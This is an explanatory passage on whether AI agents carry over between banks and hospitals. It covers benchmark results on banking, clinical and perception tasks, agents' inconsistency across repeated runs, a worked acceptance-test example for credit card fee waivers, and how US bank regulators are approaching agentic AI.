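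A clear manual probably makes an agent's job easier than hundreds of linked documents do, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so these scores don't measure how much a bank would gain by rewriting its policies. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits of these tests in which small ambiguities in a rule's wording changed whether an agent's work counted as a success. A bank would want to settle such ambiguities before blaming the agent.

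### Agents that work in hospital records

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The agent had to find information in the patient's record, interpret it, place orders and write up the plan. Each task took an average of 27 tool calls. The tasks were divided into a total of 670 checkpoints, such as whether the agent had prescribed the right drug at a suitable dose.

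The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, and the best open-source model completed 19%. The models failed at every stage, from finding data to placing orders, so no single change would fix most of the failures. Stronger models have appeared since this test in May 2026, so the best score is probably higher now.

An earlier test, *MedAgentBench* (2025), gave 12 models 300 tasks in a simulated record system with 100 patients. Liu and colleagues describe most of the tasks as single steps, such as looking up one laboratory value. The models showed promise, but the test's developers judged them not yet highly reliable.

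Both tests use records from Stanford. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests agents on questions about records from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. Its tasks are also different, so comparing the scores wouldn't show what happens when an agent moves from Stanford to Boston.

All three tests supply the records in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. A common format may help agents move between hospitals, because they are less likely to look in the wrong field. But the same entry can still mean different things at different hospitals. For example, two hospitals can both store a sepsis diagnosis in the correct FHIR field, while one records it on suspicion and the other waits for test results.

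### General models and a hospital's own outcomes

An agent might also have to make predictions, for example to decide which patients need a phone call after discharge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, compared general-purpose models with Lang1, a language model they had trained on web text and notes from NYU Langone Health in New York. The models read a patient's notes and predicted one of five things: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, or whether the insurer would deny the claim.

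Without further training, the general models did well only at predicting death, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. On the other four tasks, their AUROCs were between 0.37 and 0.72. A one-billion-parameter version of Lang1, fine-tuned on NYU's outcomes, beat the best untuned model on every task, with an AUROC 0.02 higher for deaths and 0.24 higher for insurance denials. It also beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size.

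The general models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which are now old. Newer ones may do better, but they would still lack the outcomes of this hospital's past claims. Without those outcomes, Lang1 could not predict denials, even after training on NYU's notes. Before fine-tuning, its AUROC was 0.48 for readmissions and 0.43 for denials, no better than guessing. After training on past denials, its AUROC for denials was 0.87.

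Jiang and colleagues then tested readmission predictions on patients from a Boston hospital. They compared Lang1 with a general model of similar size, Llama 3.2:

| Outcomes used for fine-tuning | Lang1's AUROC in Boston | Llama 3.2's AUROC in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| NYU's | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| The Boston hospital's | 0.68 | 0.58 |

After the same training, Lang1 scored 0.77 at NYU and 0.66 at the Boston hospital. Most of that drop seems to reflect how hard the Boston cases were to rank from the data available. A version fine-tuned on the Boston hospital's outcomes scored only 0.01 higher there, a difference that could be due to chance.

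Llama did slightly better when trained on another hospital's outcomes than on the hospital's own. NYU had many more labelled cases, and when the researchers cut its data to the size of the Boston set, Llama performed similarly with either set. A hospital with few past cases might therefore benefit from using a model fine-tuned elsewhere.

However, NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* reports that an earlier NYU language model lost accuracy when moved between the system's hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn, and that fine-tuning restored it. The researchers attributed the loss to differences between the hospitals' patients.

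### Why one correct answer is weak evidence

A sepsis model with fixed parameters always gives the same score for the same data. An agent may handle the same request differently on different days, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An organisation therefore needs to know how often the agent succeeds at a task, as well as whether it can.

GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the PhysicianBench tasks on a single run, but only 28% on all three runs. If every task had the same 46% chance of success on each run, the agent would have completed about 10% (0.46³) on all three. It must therefore be fairly consistent on some tasks and erratic on others. The results on τ-Banking were similar. One version of the GPT-5.2 agent completed 24.7% of tasks on average and 13.4% on all four runs, compared with the 0.4% expected if every task had the same chance of success.

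Models are also inconsistent on very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. One was to count the mugs without rising steam in a picture of coffee mugs. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%.

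These questions aren't typical of office work. The researchers built them from questions that at least one model had got wrong, and problems with seeing images accounted for 73% of the errors. They also tested single answers, not agents. But a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. An agent that gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time, and can't correct itself, finishes without an error only 82% of the time.

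A bank that tries a request only once can easily miss an occasional error. If the agent gets the request wrong 10% of the time, one run has a 10% chance of exposing the error, five runs have a 41% chance, and 22 runs have a 90% chance.

### One agent at two banks

Suppose two banks use the same agent for their credit card customers. Bank A waives one late fee in any 12 months, and its agent can offer a two-month payment pause to customers who are short of money. Bank B waives one in any 24 months and has a hardship team that can reduce a customer's interest rate and payments for a year. Each bank has put its policies in the documents the agent searches.

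Bank B's experienced staff also follow an unwritten practice. If a customer mentions trouble paying, they transfer the customer to the hardship team before discussing the fee, because they have noticed that people who get the fee waived tend to leave satisfied and then miss the next payment. The bank wants to reach these customers early, but its documents cover only who qualifies for a waiver.

A customer writes that she has lost her job, missed a payment and would like the bank to remove the $35 fee. At Bank B, the agent finds the waiver rule, confirms that she has had no waiver in 24 months, removes the fee and ends the conversation. The agent breaks no written rule, and the customer is pleased. But she never hears about the hardship team, and three months later she is 90 days behind.

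At Bank A, the agent could rightly have removed the fee and offered the pause. At Bank B, it made the same kind of mistake as the hospital's cost algorithm, doing well at a task close to, but different from, the one the bank cared about. A vendor that measures success by the share of conversations completed without help from staff would count this conversation as a success.

Each bank can look for such mistakes with an acceptance test, a set of trial cases that the agent must pass before it deals with customers. The customer service benchmarks offer a template. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a τ-bench task consists of a customer's identity and history, the customer's goal, the contents of the database and the rules that the agent must follow. The two banks could write these cases:

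| Reason the customer gives for the late payment | Customer's record | Right result at Bank A | Right result at Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot | No earlier waiver | Waive the fee | Waive the fee |
| Forgot | Last waiver 18 months ago | Waive the fee | Refuse |
| Lost job | No earlier waiver | Waive the fee and offer a pause | Transfer, and leave the fee alone |
| "They cut my hours and the rent comes first" | No earlier waiver | Waive the fee and offer a pause | Transfer, and leave the fee alone |
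| Was busy helping a sister who lost her job | No earlier waiver | Waive the fee | Waive the fee |
| Forgot, and claims never to have had a waiver | Last waiver 5 months ago | Refuse | Refuse |

The case with a waiver 18 months ago would show whether the agent assumes Bank B has a 12-month rule. The case of the customer who has lost her job would show that Bank B has a goal it hasn't stated. Bank B could then tell the agent to transfer anyone who mentions a lost job, but the agent might still miss the customer whose hours were cut, and it might transfer the customer who was helping her sister. The false claim about earlier waivers tests whether the agent checks the record.

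Only someone who knew Bank B's goal could have written down the right result for the customer who lost her job. A tester working from the policy documents would have marked the agent's wrong action as correct. The bank could find such cases by asking the hardship team, or by giving the agent past requests and comparing its actions with what experienced staff did. When the actions differ, staff should explain why, since the agent may sometimes be right.

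The test should also cover what the agent tells the customer. The banking task in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models can build agents, counts a conversation as a success only if the records are correct at the end and the agent has communicated every required fact. A check like this would catch an agent that transfers a customer without explaining that the fee still stands.

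Bank B could write each of its six cases in five ways and run each version ten times, for 300 conversations. If the agent makes no mistakes, the bank can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1% on conversations like these, because an agent with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

This test could take hours, whereas testing a credit scorecard may require years of repayment data. But 300 runs of six cases provide no evidence about how the agent handles lost cards or disputed payments. Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers lack much of the variety in how real people write and how much they know. The bank could therefore follow the test with a silent run, in which the agent drafts replies and actions but staff handle the customers.

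Permissions can limit the remaining risk. Bank B might let the agent transfer customers freely but require a person to approve any waiver for someone who seems short of money. The more harm a mistake would do compared with a short delay, the stronger the case for asking a person first. The same reasoning applies when setting an alert threshold.

### Can an agent adapt just by reading local policy?

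Once Bank B knows about the problem, it can add a sentence to the agent's instructions. The main reason to expect agents to move between organisations more easily than predictive models is that they can follow written local rules without retraining. A hospital can't, for example, tell a sepsis model in plain English that local staff order lactate for nearly everyone.

The clearest support comes from a test of household robots. *LUDIUS* (2026) gave models explicit rules about how to behave in a particular home, then reversed the rules. Models succeeded in 57 cases under the original rules, and in 56 of those they also succeeded under the reversed rules. They were evidently following the rules they had received rather than a general idea of how households work.

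The telecom and airline scores also suggest that agents can follow a company's rules well when they have a manual. On τ-Banking, however, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60% of the tasks even with exactly the documents it needed. Current models do much better, but the hard part is often working out how several rules apply together, as with the open dispute and the credit limit.

LUDIUS also leaves out cases in which a model failed under the original rules, so 56 out of 57 measures whether models that succeeded under those rules still succeed when the rules change, not how often models succeed overall. And a home with a few stated rules is much simpler than a bank with 698 documents.

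An agent can't learn information by reading if nobody has written it down. It could ask, and AppSci-Bench tests something close to this, since the model that builds the banking agent has to elicit the operating rules. At Bank B, though, the agent had no reason to ask, because it had found a rule that seemed to settle the matter.

Another option is to let the agent keep notes on its mistakes. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a second version of MedAgentBench in which the agent has a memory that adds an instruction after each failure. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies how agents can learn from feedback after deployment without changes to the model's parameters. It uses τ-Banking because organisations hold a lot of internal knowledge that was never in the training data.

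Such a memory depends on someone recognising the failure. If Bank B's customers give the agent high ratings after it waives their fees, those ratings could strengthen the habit the bank wants to break. The bank would need a better signal, such as whether customers who mentioned money trouble later fell behind on payments.

The NYU results point to a further limit. An agent can learn from a policy document which patients should get a follow-up call, but not which patients will return to hospital. An agent with access to past outcomes might be able to build a local risk model itself. The hospital would then need to check that model's ranking, calibration and threshold, as it would for any other predictive model.

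### Failures that many organisations share

If every bank built its own scorecard, each would make somewhat different mistakes. If a person who deserves a loan applies to five banks that each have a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, and the banks' mistakes are unrelated, all five will refuse once in 100,000 times. If all five rely on the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the chance is 10%. Real banks would fall between these extremes, because each gives its agent different instructions and data. Generic scorecards already create some of this risk.

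Agents bought from different vendors might still fail on the same cases. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models from several developers all failed on 461 of 2,876 questions (16%) in all three runs. If each model had missed half the questions independently, all eight would have failed together on only 0.4%, even in a single run. Such errors coincide because some questions are harder than others. A bank that uses a second model to check its agent shouldn't assume that the second will catch everything the first misses.

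One advantage of shared failures is that an organisation that finds one can warn the others, and the vendor can then correct the model for everyone. But Bank B must still test for itself whether the agent sends the right people to its hardship team.

Corrections create another problem, because test results apply only to the version tested. Suppose Bank B's agent passes 190 of 200 test cases, and after the vendor updates the model, it again passes 190. The new version could still pass eight cases that the old one failed and fail eight that the old one passed, including some about hardship. The bank would miss these changes if it compared only the totals, so it needs to compare the results case by case.

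Such changes may not show in the model's name. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models through many providers, tests them continuously on the airline tasks because a score depends on both the model and the company that runs it. Two banks that use a model with the same name through different providers may therefore get different results. A bank could also accidentally change its agent's behaviour by editing a policy or replacing a tool.

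In Scotland, the mammography program's recall rate jumped after an upgrade to the X-ray machines, although the program stayed the same. A bank can guard against similar surprises by using a fixed version of the model if the vendor allows it, logging every change to the model, documents and tools, and rerunning its test cases after each change. Retesting takes less work for an agent than for a sepsis model, because the bank can reuse simulated conversations instead of collecting new outcomes.

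### What US bank regulators expect

SR 26-2, the April 2026 guidance on model risk, excludes agents, but banks still have to manage the risks of using them. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance recommends that banks use their broader risk management practices to decide what controls these tools need.

The OCC (2026) said the regulators would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but gave no date. At the end of April, Sullivan & Cromwell still described the request as a plan.

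The OCC then issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, on November 4. The agency uses "super intelligence" to mean everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, but says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems. Its subjects include these systems' permitted uses, testing, monitoring, human oversight and vendors.

The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could cause, not to how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, Bank B should worry more about the customers its agent fails to send to the hardship team than about a mistaken $35 waiver.

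However, the framework creates no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It gives examiners questions to consider, but a bank that skips an acceptance test doesn't break a new rule.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have taken a similar approach. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go further. They have warned that AI threatens the financial system, and they oppose the federal agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

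Banking regulators are stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Tests at individual banks would not be enough to detect threats to the stability of the whole system. Each bank might find that its agent rarely fails, but only a regulator that compared the banks' results could see whether the agents fail on the same cases.
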